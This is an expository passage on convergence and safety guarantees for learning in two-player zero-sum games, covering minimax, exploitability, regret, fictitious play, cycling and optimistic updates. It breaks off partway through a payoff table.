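# Safety and convergence guarantees for learning in two-player zero-sum games

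## What do convergence and safety mean in a zero-sum game?

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain always equals the other player's loss. Chess and Go are examples if a win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0, and so is two-player poker. Programs that play such games well usually learn by having two learners, often copies of the same program, play each other repeatedly and adjust their behaviour. Game theory provides a target for the learners, the Nash equilibrium, and a guarantee about the payoff of a player who reaches it. It is harder to determine whether learners reach the equilibrium, how fast they do so, and how useful the guarantee is in practice. These questions all rest on a few definitions, most of which can be illustrated with a game in which each player has two actions.

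### Matrix games and the minimax theorem

The simplest zero-sum game lasts one move. A row player and a column player simultaneously pick a row and a column from a table of numbers, and the column player pays the row player the number where the two meet. The table is the payoff matrix $A$, and the game is called a matrix game. The two players' payoffs can add to any constant, not just zero, because subtracting that constant from the payoffs turns the game into a zero-sum one (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025, *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*).

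A policy (older texts write "strategy") gives a probability for each action. A pure policy puts everything on one action, and a mixed policy spreads the probability around. If the row player uses probabilities $x$ and the column player uses $y$, the row player's expected payoff is

$$u(x,y) = x^\top A y = \sum_{i,j} x_i A_{ij}\, y_j .$$

The row player tries to maximise this number and the column player tries to minimise it. Papers differ on which player maximises, so comparing their results requires care with signs.

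Players mix because predictable players lose. Take this game, which will serve as the running example:

| | Column plays first action | Column plays second action |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays first action | 2 | −1 |
| Row plays second action | −1 | 1 |

If the row player commits to either row, a column player who knows this can choose the column that gives the row player −1. If the column player commits to a column, a row player who knows this can get 2 or 1, depending on the column. With pure policies, then, the row player can guarantee only −1 and the column player cannot hold the row player below 1, so each does much better by moving second.

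Mixing removes that advantage. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite matrix game satisfies

$$\max_x \min_y \, x^\top A y \;=\; \min_y \max_x \, x^\top A y .$$

The row player announces a policy and the column player responds on the left side; the order is reversed on the right. The left side can never exceed the right, since knowing the other player's policy can only help. More surprisingly, the two sides are equal, which *Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026) presents as the central result on zero-sum games. Their common number is the value of the game, $v$. The row player can secure a payoff of at least $v$ whatever the column player does, and the column player can hold it to at most $v$. Finiteness matters because some games with infinitely many actions have no value.

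The announcement tells the opponent the row player's probabilities, but not which row is drawn. In the game above, a column player who could see the chosen row before moving would pick the −1 outcome every time, and mixing would not help the row player.

### The same game in numbers

Suppose the row player puts probability $p$ on its first action. It earns $2p-(1-p)=3p-1$ on average against the first column and $-p+(1-p)=1-2p$ against the second. The first expression rises with $p$ and the second falls, so the row player's worst-case average payoff is highest where they are equal, at $p=0.4$, where both are 0.2. Because the matrix is symmetric, the same algebra shows that if the column player puts probability 0.4 on its first action, neither row earns more than 0.2 on average. The row player can guarantee 0.2 and the column player can keep it from earning more, so the value of the game is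 0.2.

A best response is a policy that does as well as possible against a given opponent policy. Some single action is always among the best responses, because a mixed policy earns a weighted average of what its actions earn. To find a policy's worst case it is therefore enough to try the opponent's actions one at a time:

| Row player's policy | Against first column | Against second column | Worst case | Shortfall from the value |
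|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always first action | 2 | −1 | −1 | 1.2 |
| Always second action | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1.2 |
| Uniform (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Equilibrium (0.4, 0.6) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last column gives the policy's exploitability, which is how far below the game's value a best-responding opponent can push its payoff. For the column player, exploitability is how far above the game's value a best-responding row player can push the payment.

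Now let both players play uniformly. A best-responding column player would switch to its second action and hold the row player to 0. A best-responding row player would switch to its first action and make the column player concede 0.5. The distance between those two numbers is the duality gap,

$$\mathrm{gap}(x,y)=\max_{x'} u(x',y)-\min_{y'} u(x,y') ,$$

and here it is 0.5. It splits into the row player's exploitability of 0.2 and the column player's of 0.3, a decomposition that Ding writes out for games with states as well. The gap has a practical advantage over its two parts: computing it takes two best responses and no knowledge of the value. Other names for it are in use. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025), in *The Harder Path*, call it the exploitability gap, and Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, call it the Nash gap.

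When the two uniform policies play each other, the row player averages 0.25, which is more than the value of the game, even though its policy is exploitable. Results against one particular opponent are poor evidence about the worst case, for a large trained system as much as for a two-by-two game.

A pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium if each is a best response to the other. The duality gap is zero exactly at such pairs, so it is the natural measure of convergence. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that an equilibrium exists in finite games with any number of players, and noted that in the two-person zero-sum case this result is equivalent to von Neumann's theorem.

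### What an equilibrium policy secures

Let $(x^*,y^*)$ be an equilibrium. The column player's policy is a best response, so any other $y$ would leave the row player at least as well off: $u(x^*,y)\ge u(x^*,y^*)$. The row player's policy is a best response too, so no $x$ earns more than $u(x^*,y^*)$ against $y^*$, and hence no $x$ can secure more than that. The equilibrium payoff is therefore the most the row player can secure, which is the value, and

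$$u(x^*,y)\ \ge\ v \quad\text{for every } y .$$

This is the security guarantee, and it holds against every opponent, including one that is irrational, does not play its half of an equilibrium, or is unlike any met in training. For a policy $x$ with exploitability $e$, the definition gives a weaker guarantee, $u(x,y)\ge v-e$ for every $y$. Both players' exploitabilities are non-negative and add up to the duality gap, so if the gap is 0.01, each player's worst-case payoff is within 0.01 of the value of the game to that player. A proof that the gap shrinks therefore also proves that the worst case improves, which is why convergence and safety should be studied together.

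The guarantee has other limits. The equilibrium row policy in the example earns an average of exactly 0.2 against either column, and therefore against any opponent. If the opponent always plays the first column, a best response would earn 2 per round, but the equilibrium policy still earns only 0.2. The guarantee also applies only to the average payoff. When both players use their equilibrium policies, the row player receives −1 in 48% of rounds.

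A game can have many equilibria, and in a two-player zero-sum game this causes no trouble. Take two of them, $(x_1,y_1)$ and $(x_2,y_2)$, and follow the payoffs round in a circle:

$$u(x_1,y_1)\ge u(x_2,y_1)\ge u(x_2,y_2)\ge u(x_1,y_2)\ge u(x_1,y_1).$$

The first step holds because $x_1$ is a best response to $y_1$, and the second because $y_2$ minimises against $x_2$. The other two follow in the same way with the roles exchanged. The chain starts and ends with the same payoff, so all four payoffs are equal. This means $x_1$ does as well against $y_2$ as $x_2$ does, so it is also a best response to $y_2$. By the same reasoning, $y_2$ is a best response to $x_1$, so the pair $(x_1,y_2)$ is itself an equilibrium. Two learners trained separately can therefore each play a strategy from a different equilibrium and still be in equilibrium together. Freihaut and colleagues also note that the set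 of equilibria is convex, so weighted averages of equilibria are equilibria too.

Both facts fail once the payoffs are no longer opposed. Yang and colleagues use the example of two cars at an intersection, each of which can rush or yield, with equilibria (rush, yield) and (yield, rush). With illustrative payoffs, rushing past a car that yields earns 2 and yielding to it earns 0, two yielding cars earn 1 each, and a crash costs each car 10. If one driver plays "rush" from the first equilibrium and the other plays "rush" from the second, they crash. "Rush" also doesn't guarantee its equilibrium payoff of 2, since the other driver can turn it into −10 by rushing too. The proofs above fail at the steps that use the column player's best response. In a zero-sum game, an opponent can lower your payoff only by raising its own, which it can't do by deviating from an equilibrium. At the intersection,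 an opponent can lower both payoffs at once, and equilibrium only rules out deviations that benefit the player who deviates.

The results no longer hold with a third player, even if all payoffs still sum to zero. Suppose the intersection also has a bystander who has only one action and receives minus the sum of the drivers' payoffs. The total is now always zero, but the drivers' incentives have not changed and they can still crash. Adding such a bystander turns any two-player game into a three-player zero-sum game. When a player's two opponents both have real choices, they can also change their policies together, whereas an equilibrium rules out only profitable deviations by one player at a time. Equilibria are also harder to compute outside the two-player zero-sum case, where, according to Yang and colleagues, linear programming finds one in polynomial time. The problem is PPAD-hard for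 two-player games with general payoffs, and is generally believed to be PPAD-hard for three-player zero-sum games. In practice, this means that every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case.

### Games with states

Most games of interest last longer than one move. The standard model for these is the Markov game, or stochastic game, which Shapley (1953) introduced in *Stochastic Games*. At each step, the players see the current state and choose actions simultaneously. The state and the two actions determine a payoff and the probabilities of the next state. A policy gives action probabilities for every state (and, in a game of fixed length, for every step). The value $u$ becomes the expected total payoff. A matrix game is the special case with one state and one step.

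If one player's policy stays fixed, the other faces a Markov decision process, the ordinary single-player problem of reinforcement learning. So finding a best response, and therefore measuring exploitability, is a reinforcement-learning problem. The security guarantee and the interchange argument rely only on best-response inequalities, so they carry over to Markov games unchanged, provided an equilibrium exists. Ding remarks in a footnote that the matrix-game existence theorem does not apply directly, because the expected payoff is no longer linear in each player's policy. The probability of reaching a late state depends on the product of action probabilities in earlier states. Shapley's paper contained the first existence proof for two-player zero-sum Markov games, according to *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*. The usual argument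 uses a Bellman equation, which breaks the long game into one matrix game per state.

In a game with states, an equilibrium policy must also play well in states that equilibrium play never visits. Freihaut and colleagues construct a game with three states in which the second player alone decides where to go from the start. One choice leads to a state with a payoff of 0. The other leads to a guessing game worth 1 to the first player, so at equilibrium the second player avoids it. A first player trained to imitate recordings of equilibrium play never sees the guessing game and does not learn how to play it. Going there is a mistake against a true equilibrium policy but a good move against the imitation, so a policy can match an equilibrium in every recorded game and still lack its guarantee. Freihaut and colleagues also prove that for every algorithm restricted to such recordings, there is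 a game of $H$ steps in which the expected Nash gap is at least $(H-1)/60$.

### Learning by repeated play

A learner usually starts without knowing the payoffs. It plays round after round, using policy $x_t$ in round $t$ against an opponent's $y_t$, and updates as it goes. The classical measure of its performance is regret: how much more it would have earned with the best fixed policy in hindsight,

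$$\mathrm{Reg}_T=\max_x\sum_{t=1}^T u(x,y_t)-\sum_{t=1}^T u(x_t,y_t).$$

A no-regret learner is one whose average regret, $\mathrm{Reg}_T/T$, tends to zero whatever the opponent does. Regret depends on how the opponent actually played, whereas exploitability assumes the worst possible opponent, but the two are connected. If both players in the running example keep playing uniformly, the row player averages 0.25 a round when its first action would have averaged 0.5, and the column player loses an average of 0.25 when its second action would have lost nothing. Their regrets of 0.25 a round add up to 0.5, which equals the duality gap. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) credits the general link between regret and equilibrium to Freund and Schapire (1999).

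How well a learner can do depends on what it sees after each round. With full-information feedback, it sees what every one of its actions would have earned. Against a uniform column player, the row player would see 0.5 for its first action and 0 for its second. With bandit feedback, it sees only the payoff of the action it took, such as −1, perhaps with noise. Hedge, a widely used rule that shifts probability exponentially towards better actions, needs full information. Its bandit counterpart, EXP3, has to estimate the payoffs of the actions it did not choose. Hait and colleagues study a case in between, where the learner also sees the opponent's action and can tell which cell of the table the payoff came from. A seller who can look up a competitor's price gets this kind of feedback, as does a defender who observes which targets an attacker probed.

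Learning is uncoupled when each player updates from its own observations alone, without seeing the opponent's actions or policy. Fiegel and colleagues concede that this is hard to define mathematically, because two players could in principle signal to each other through unusual choices of policy. Uncoupled learning is still the natural assumption when opponents do not cooperate.

"The learners converge" can mean several things. Average-iterate convergence means that the average of all policies played so far approaches equilibrium, while last-iterate convergence means that the current policy does. The running example shows that the first can hold without the second. Suppose the row player plays its first action with certainty in two of every five rounds and its second action with certainty in the other three. Its average policy over each five rounds is the equilibrium, (0.4, 0.6), which has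 exploitability zero. But its policy in any single round is pure and has exploitability 1.2, and an opponent who spots the schedule wins 1 every round. Simple learning rules tend to cycle, so similar behavior can arise in practice.

Hait and colleagues also list weaker notions than last-iterate convergence. Random-iterate convergence requires the duality gap to be small on average over the rounds, and best-iterate convergence requires it to be small in at least one round. Last-iterate convergence implies both. A small average gap also implies that the average policy has a small gap, because the gap is a convex function and so its value at the average policy is at most its average over the rounds. The schedule in the previous paragraph shows that the converse is false.

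An average policy can be practical to use in a small game, where computing it means adding up some tables. For a neural network, Fiegel and colleagues observe that it is unclear how to compute the average, since averaging the weights of two networks does not average their behaviour. One could store every past version and draw one at random before each game, but the memory required grows with training. In practice people often deploy the last version, and only a last-iterate result applies to that policy.

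### Three meanings of "safe"

The security guarantee applies to a finished policy, whose expected payoff stays above $v-e$ whatever the opponent does. It does not cover how the learner behaved during training.

People who train a system in the real world often care about limiting its losses while it learns. A regret bound does this only loosely. In the running example, regret of 100 over 10,000 rounds averages 0.01 a round, but it allows 33 rounds in which the learner earns −1 when the best action would have earned 2. Hait and colleagues point out that low regret requires good play in most rounds, whereas last-iterate convergence requires reasonably good play in every round. They cite the upper-confidence-bound algorithm, a standard method for the one-player problem, which has optimal regret but still occasionally picks bad actions to explore. When a single bad round does serious harm, the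 relevant requirement is reasonably good play in every round.

In robotics and control, "safe" usually means that the system never enters a forbidden state, such as a collision. A payoff guarantee alone does not ensure this. If a successful run scores 10 and a crash scores −100, a controller that crashes once in twenty runs still averages 4.5, so a guarantee of 4.5 against every opponent would allow that crash rate. If the payoff is instead 1 for a run that avoids the forbidden states and 0 otherwise, the value of the game is the probability of avoiding them that the controller can guarantee against the worst opponent. Only a value of 1 means that the system never enters them (strictly, with probability one).

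Whichever meaning is used, the guarantee holds only for the game and payoffs as modelled. If the top-left payoff in the running example is really 1 but was recorded as 2, the policy (0.4, 0.6) earns −0.2 against the first column, below its calculated floor of 0.2. If every entry is accurate to within $\delta$, the floor drops by at most $\delta$, but an omitted action can lower it by any amount. For example, if the table leaves out a third column action that always pays the row player −3, the policy is still an equilibrium policy for the modelled game, but it loses 3 a round in the real game whenever the column player uses that action.

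## Why do simple learning rules cycle?

Standard learning rules behave much like the artificial fixed schedule above, whose average was at equilibrium even though every single policy was easy to exploit. Under the best-known rules, which are fictitious play, multiplicative weights and gradient descent-ascent, each player moves towards whatever has worked against the opponent so far. This gives the opponent a reason to move as well, and the two players can cycle around the equilibrium indefinitely.

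### Fictitious play

George Brown proposed fictitious play in 1949 to compute equilibria. Each player counts how often the opponent has chosen each action, treats those frequencies as the opponent's policy, and plays a best response to them. Both players then update their counts and repeat.

In the running example, the row player does better with its first row when the column player has used the first column more than 40% of the time. The column player does better with its first column when the row player has used the first row less than 40% of the time. Suppose both start with their first action and break ties in its favour. The column player switches to its second column in round 2, and the row player switches to its second row in round 4. The column player switches back in round 9 and the row player in round 13. The row player's first four runs on a single action last 3, 9, 11 and 21 rounds.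 Runs tend to lengthen because a longer history takes more rounds to outweigh.

The frequencies slowly approach equilibrium, with a duality gap of 0.5 after 10 rounds and 0.27 after 44. The policies in use never improve, because each one is a single action and any pair of single actions in this game has a duality gap of at least 2.

In rock-paper-scissors, the cycle is regular enough to calculate an exact rate. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives the sequence of play when both players start with the same action and break ties in a fixed order: one round of the first action, three of the second, five of the third, seven of the first, and so on. After $t=9k^2$ rounds, the best action would have earned a total of $2k$ against the opponent's history. Because the game is symmetric, the duality gap of the players' average strategies is twice that total divided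 by $t$, which is $4/(9k)$, or $4/(3\sqrt t)$. The gap is about 0.044 after 900 rounds, and reducing it to one-tenth of that takes 100 times as many rounds.

### How slow can fictitious play be?

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages converge to equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game. Her argument implies that in a game with $m$ rows and $n$ columns the gap shrinks at least as fast as $t^{-1/(m+n-2)}$, up to a constant. With ten actions per player, this bound is $t^{-1/18}$, so cutting it tenfold takes $10^{18}$ times as many rounds. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the true rate is $t^{-1/2}$ in every game, as it is in rock-paper-scissors.

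Daskalakis and Pan refuted one version of Karlin's conjecture in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014). Their game is the $n\times n$ identity matrix, in which the row player wins 1 if both players name the same action and 0 otherwise. Ties between best responses are common in this game. An adversary who chooses how to break every tie can embed a slow run of the game with $n-1$ actions in a run of the game with $n$, and the gap then shrinks only as $t^{-1/n}$. The counterexample depends heavily on adversarial tie-breaking. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono proved in 2021 that fictitious play achieves Karlin's rate on the same matrices when ties are broken in a fixed order. This left open the weaker conjecture that the rate holds under any ordinary tie-breaking rule.

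Wang disproved that too, with a game of ten actions per player in which no ties occur after the first round, so no tie-breaking rule can help. The game joins three copies of rock-paper-scissors. Play stays in one copy for a long stretch, then moves to the next, and the payoffs between copies cancel much of the progress from earlier stretches. After $k$ stretches, about $k^3$ rounds have passed and the best action's total payoff has grown to about $k^2$. The gap after $t$ rounds is therefore of order $1/k$, or $t^{-1/3}$.

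Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, turned this into a recursion. They start from rock-paper-scissors and repeatedly embed the current game in a larger one whose extra actions reset the scores after each long stretch. For every $k\ge 2$, this gives a game with $(k+1)^2-5$ actions per player in which the gap shrinks as $t^{-1/k}$, again without ties after a prescribed first move, so no single exponent works for all games. With 76 actions the rate is $t^{-1/8}$, and a tenfold smaller gap takes a hundred million times as many rounds. They developed the construction with help from ChatGPT and Gemini and formalised it in the proof assistant Lean, so the result does not depend only on people checking a long proof.

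These are carefully engineered games, and they don't show that fictitious play is this slow on typical ones. Abernethy and colleagues credit Lazarsfeld, Piliouras, Sim and Wibisono (2025) with showing that Karlin's rate holds for a family of generalised rock-paper-scissors games when both players start the same way and use the same tie-breaking rule. Which other games have this rate is an open question, and it is unclear whether games with $n$ actions and fixed tie-breaking can be as slow as Robinson's bound allows. Discrete moves are part of the reason for the slow convergence. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) recounts a 1998 result of Harris that the gap shrinks as $1/t$ if the players adjust continuously. Outside zero-sum games, fictitious play can fail to converge. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) describes a three-action variant of rock-paper-scissors, found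 by Lloyd Shapley in 1964, in which fictitious play never reaches an equilibrium.

Fictitious play is also unsafe against an opponent who knows the rule. In the running example, such an opponent can predict the next row and pick the column that gives the row player −1 every round. The better of the two rows in hindsight would have averaged at least 0.2, because no column policy can hold both rows below the value of the game. The row player's regret therefore averages at least 1.2 per round, however long they play. Robinson's theorem applies only when both players follow the rule, so it guarantees nothing against an opponent who doesn't.

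### Rules with low regret

Multiplicative weights, the rule introduced above as Hedge, avoids this by changing the policy gradually. Let $g_t(i)$ be the payoff that action $i$ would have earned in round $t$. The player multiplies each action's probability by an exponential factor and rescales the results to add up to one:

$$x_{t+1}(i)=\frac{x_t(i)\,e^{\eta g_t(i)}}{\sum_j x_t(j)\,e^{\eta g_t(j)}} .$$

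The step size $\eta$ controls how strongly the player reacts. In the running example, with $\eta=0.1$ and both players starting from uniform policies, the row player's two rows have payoffs of 0.5 and 0, so it raises the probability of the first row from 0.5 to about 0.512. The column player would lose 0.5 in the first column and nothing in the second, so it lowers the probability of the first column from 0.5 to about 0.488.

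Gradient descent-ascent adds scaled payoffs to each player's policy instead of multiplying the policy by their exponentials. The row player adds $\eta A y_t$ to its policy, which moves it in the direction that raises its payoff fastest, while the column player subtracts $\eta A^\top x_t$ from its own. If the result isn't a valid probability distribution, the player replaces it with the nearest valid distribution. From the same start and with the same step size, the row player's first probability becomes 0.525 and the column player's becomes 0.475.

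Both rules have average regret that tends to zero against any opponent if the step size is chosen well. Farina (2024), in *Learning in games*, bounds the regret of multiplicative weights over $T$ rounds by

$$\frac{\ln n}{\eta}+\eta T ,$$

for $n$ actions and payoffs between −1 and 1. A small step makes the first term large, because the player takes a long time to leave its starting policy. A large step makes the second term large, because the player overreacts to each round. The choice $\eta=\sqrt{\ln n/T}$ balances them and gives regret of at most $2\sqrt{T\ln n}$, so average regret falls as one over the square root of $T$. The bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of actions, which matters in games with very many of them. A related rule, regret matching, plays each action in proportion to its positive regret. It has no step size to tune, and Farina notes that it tends to do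 better in practice despite a worse dependence on $n$. Counterfactual regret minimisation, a method for games such as poker, builds on it.

### From low regret to equilibrium

Suppose that after $T$ rounds each player's average regret is at most $r$. Write $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ for the averages of the policies they played. Expected payoff is linear in each player's policy, so the average payoff of a fixed $x$ against $y_1,\dots,y_T$ is just $u(x,\bar y)$, and the same holds for the column player. The two regret conditions then become

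$$\max_x u(x,\bar y)-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T u(x_t,y_t)\le r ,\qquad
\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T u(x_t,y_t)-\min_y u(\bar x,y)\le r .$$

Adding them cancels the payoff the players actually received:

$$\mathrm{gap}(\bar x,\bar y)=\max_x u(x,\bar y)-\min_y u(\bar x,y)\le 2r .$$

Farina shows that the gap equals the sum of the two average regrets. The argument also proves von Neumann's minimax theorem, because the two sides of his equation can differ by at most the gap of any pair of policies, and no-regret learners make that gap arbitrarily small.

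If both players use multiplicative weights for 10,000 rounds in a game with two actions each and payoffs between −1 and 1, each player's average regret is at most 0.017. Their averaged policies therefore have a duality gap of at most 0.034, so neither policy can fall short of the game's value by more than 0.034 against any opponent. Multiplicative weights achieves this rate in every game, unlike fictitious play.

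The theorem requires a suitable step size and a fixed game. The step size in the bound depends on $T$, so the players must either know in advance how long they will play or reduce the step as they go. If they play indefinitely with a fixed step, the general analysis bounds average regret only by a multiple of the step, as Cheung's *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* (2018) points out about earlier accounts. If the matrix changes from round to round, the average payoff against $y_1,\dots,y_T$ is no longer the payoff against $\bar y$. *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (Fiez, Sim and colleagues, 2021) constructs games whose payoffs vary periodically but whose equilibrium is fixed, and the players' average strategies still fail to converge to it.

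Nothing in the proof restricts the individual policies $x_t$ and $y_t$. They can go anywhere as long as their averages have low regret.

### Orbits around the equilibrium

Let $p$ be the probability that the row player plays its first row, and $q$ the probability that the column player plays its first column. In the running example, the row player gains by raising $p$ when $q$ is above 0.4 and by lowering $p$ when $q$ is below 0.4. The column player gains by lowering $q$ when $p$ is above 0.4 and by raising $q$ when $p$ is below 0.4.

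From the uniform start, $p$ rises and $q$ falls. When $q$ drops below 0.4, the row player starts lowering $p$. By the time $p$ reaches 0.4, $q$ is well below its equilibrium value, so the row player keeps lowering $p$. The column player starts raising $q$ only once $p$ drops below 0.4. Neither player stops on reaching its own equilibrium probability, because its incentive depends on the other player's probability.

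Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) proved in *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* that cycling is the normal case for a large family of rules called "follow the regularized leader". A player using such a rule picks the policy that maximises its total past payoff minus a penalty that keeps the policy from jumping to a single action. The rule becomes multiplicative weights if the penalty is based on entropy, and gradient steps if it is based on the policy's squared length, at least while all probabilities stay positive.

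The theorem applies when the players update in continuous time and the game has an interior equilibrium, where both players use every action with positive probability. Each player's penalty must be strictly convex and satisfy a smoothness condition, though the two penalties may differ. Under these conditions, from almost every starting point (all except a set of zero volume), play returns arbitrarily close to where it started, infinitely often. This property, called Poincaré recurrence, rules out convergence except in trivial cases.

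The proof tracks each player's total payoff for each action, measured relative to one reference action. How fast a player's totals change depends only on the opponent's current policy, so a set of starting points keeps its volume as it moves and can't shrink to a point. The totals could still grow without bound, so the proof also uses a quantity that stays constant and keeps them bounded. Poincaré's 1890 theorem then implies that almost every path returns near its start.

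For multiplicative weights in the running example, the constant quantity is

$$0.4\ln p+0.6\ln(1-p)+0.4\ln q+0.6\ln(1-q) .$$

Each path is a closed loop on which this sum doesn't change. From the uniform start, $p$ swings between about 0.27 and 0.54 forever. The row player's exploitability starts at 0.2 and rises to about 0.39 on every lap. The row player's average regret is still at most a constant divided by time, a faster rate than the discrete rules guarantee. So we can't tell whether the players settle from how fast the averages converge.

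If the game has no interior equilibrium, the players gradually abandon the actions that no equilibrium uses and then cycle among the rest. If the only equilibrium is a pair of single actions, each player is left with one action, so play converges to that equilibrium. Mertikopoulos and colleagues also extend the recurrence result to networks of players who compete pairwise in zero-sum games.

### Discrete steps spiral outwards

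Computers update in steps, which makes the problem worse. In the game $f(x,y)=xy$, one player chooses a real number $x$ to maximize the product and the other chooses a real number $y$ to minimize it. The equilibrium is $(0,0)$. This game is matching pennies without the limits on probabilities, since the expected payoff in matching pennies is $xy$ when $x$ and $y$ are each player's probability of heads minus its probability of tails.

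In continuous time, gradient descent-ascent sets $\dot x=y$ and $\dot y=-x$. The squared distance from equilibrium then changes at the rate $2x\dot x+2y\dot y=2xy-2xy=0$, so the players move in a circle. With simultaneous steps of size $\eta$,

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\eta y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t-\eta x_t,$$

$$x_{t+1}^2+y_{t+1}^2=(1+\eta^2)(x_t^2+y_t^2) .$$

Each step follows the tangent to the circle, so it lands outside the circle and multiplies the squared distance from the center by $1+\eta^2$. With $\eta=0.1$, that factor is 1.01, and after 100 steps the distance has grown by a factor of $1.01^{50}\approx1.64$. Smaller steps slow the spiral but can't reverse it, because $1+\eta^2$ is greater than 1 for every step size. If the players use the step size $1/\sqrt T$ that suits a run of $T$ rounds, they finish about 1.65 times as far away as they started whenever $T$ is large, so longer runs tuned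 this way don't bring the last policy any closer.

Averaging helps only at first. When learning starts from $(1,0)$ with $\eta=0.1$, the average of the first 100 points is about 0.26 from equilibrium, while the last of those points is 1.64 away. After 1,000 steps, the spiral has grown so much that even the average is about 1.45 away. The regret theorem doesn't rule this out because it assumes bounded policies and payoffs, and here they are unbounded.

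In a matrix game, probabilities can't leave the range from 0 to 1, so an outward spiral ends up near the boundary, where some probabilities are close to 0. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved this for multiplicative weights in games with an interior equilibrium. They measured distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the equilibrium to the current policies, which becomes infinite if a policy drops an action that the equilibrium uses. They showed that a discrete step never reduces this distance and that play moves away from equilibrium towards the boundary. The result holds even if the players use different or decreasing step sizes.

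Cheung independently reached the same conclusion for fixed steps. His proof uses the quantity that is constant in continuous time and shows that discretisation adds a second-order term that is positive everywhere except at equilibrium. These terms accumulate however small the step is. He also showed that if the equilibrium is unique and interior and the step is small enough, at least two of the probabilities keep falling below any positive threshold and recovering above some fixed level, so play doesn't get stuck near one edge. In the running example, a policy close to a single action has exploitability near 1.2, so a long run can easily end on one of the worst policies it played.

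The edge also helps the averages converge. Bailey and Piliouras (2019), in *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that in games with two actions per player, the average regret of gradient descent with a fixed step tends to zero. The regret theorem then implies that the averages converge, even though the policies themselves diverge from equilibrium. They expected the result to extend to larger games but did not prove it.

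### Averages of neural networks

In a small game, all of this is a minor inconvenience. A program can keep a running average beside the current policy, at a cost of one extra number per action:

$$\bar x_{t+1}=\bar x_t+\frac{x_{t+1}-\bar x_t}{t+1} .$$

It doesn't need to store past policies, and at the end it simply outputs $\bar x$.

That shortcut fails for neural networks, since averaging their weights does not average their behaviour. For example, suppose a network has one input $s$ and two hidden units, each of which multiplies $s$ by a weight and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. With input weights 1 and −1 and output weights 1 and −1, the network computes $\max(0,s)-\max(0,-s)$, which equals $s$. A second network with the same two units in the opposite order also computes $s$. But averaging the two networks makes every weight zero, so the averaged network always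 outputs zero. If the output is the log-odds between two actions, the averaged network chooses each action with equal probability, even though the two original networks have the same policy and it depends on $s$.

Averaging weights can fail even without hidden units. Suppose a single weight sets the log-odds of an action, and two versions of the policy play the action with probabilities 0.99 and 0.5. The average policy, which the regret theorem covers, plays it with probability 0.745, but averaging the weights gives about 0.91.

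Neural fictitious self-play approximates the learner's average policy by training a second network to imitate the learner's past behaviour. Errors in the imitation make the resulting policy more exploitable. Optimistic and regularised updates don't need an average, because they change the learning rule so that the current policy itself converges.

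## Which learning rules converge in the policy actually played?

In the game $f(x,y)=xy$, a plain gradient step moves the players slightly farther from the equilibrium at $(0,0)$, because each responds to the opponent's current position while the opponent is also moving. Each player can instead respond to a prediction of where the opponent will be. Another remedy is to add a penalty that pulls both players towards a chosen point, then weaken the penalty or move the point. Either change can make the current policy converge, so a program can deploy that policy without averaging it with earlier ones.

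### Looking one step ahead

The extragradient method, which Korpelevich published in 1976, begins with a trial step:

$$x'=x_t+\eta y_t,\qquad y'=y_t-\eta x_t .$$

The players then return to $(x_t,y_t)$ and take the real step, using the gradients from the trial point:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\eta y'=(1-\eta^2)x_t+\eta y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t-\eta x'=(1-\eta^2)y_t-\eta x_t .$$

Squaring and adding gives

$$x_{t+1}^2+y_{t+1}^2=(1-\eta^2+\eta^4)(x_t^2+y_t^2) .$$

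With $\eta=0.1$ the factor is 0.9901, so after 100 steps the distance from equilibrium is about 0.61 of its starting value, whereas plain gradient steps would have increased it. The method converges here for any step size below 1. The gradient at the trial point is turned slightly further round the circle, so it points slightly inwards, which more than cancels the outward drift.

Extragradient needs two gradient evaluations per step. Optimistic updates, which go back to Popov in 1980, need only one, because they reuse the gradient from the previous round:

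$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\eta(2y_t-y_{t-1}),\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t-\eta(2x_t-x_{t-1}) .$$

The term $2y_t-y_{t-1}$ is the opponent's current position plus its latest change, so each player assumes the opponent will keep moving as it just did. With $\eta=0.1$, the squared distance is soon multiplied by about 0.9899 at each step, almost the same factor as for extragradient.

The same change works for multiplicative weights. The optimistic version replaces the payoff $g_t(i)$ in the exponent with $2g_t(i)-g_{t-1}(i)$. Near the equilibrium of the running example, with $\eta=0.1$, plain multiplicative weights increases the squared distance to equilibrium (measured in log-odds) by about 1.4% per round, while the optimistic version reduces it by about 1.5%.

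### Why some optimistic rules are slow

Optimism also makes the duality gap of the average policies fall as $1/T$ instead of $1/\sqrt T$. The results for the current policy came later and have more conditions. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* (Cai, Kroer and colleagues, 2024) reviews them. Daskalakis and Panageas proved in 2019 that optimistic multiplicative weights converges if the game has a unique equilibrium and the step size is small, but they gave no rate. Wei and co-authors proved in 2021 that it converges at a linear rate, again with a unique equilibrium, meaning that the error shrinks by at least a constant factor each round. That factor depends on the game and can be arbitrarily close to 1, even among games of the same size with payoffs in the same range.

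Cai and colleagues showed that no better analysis can remove this dependence. In their game the row player pays the column player the amount shown, so it wants small numbers. With their parameter $\delta$ set to 0.01, the payments are:

| | Column plays first action | Column plays second action |
|---|---|---|
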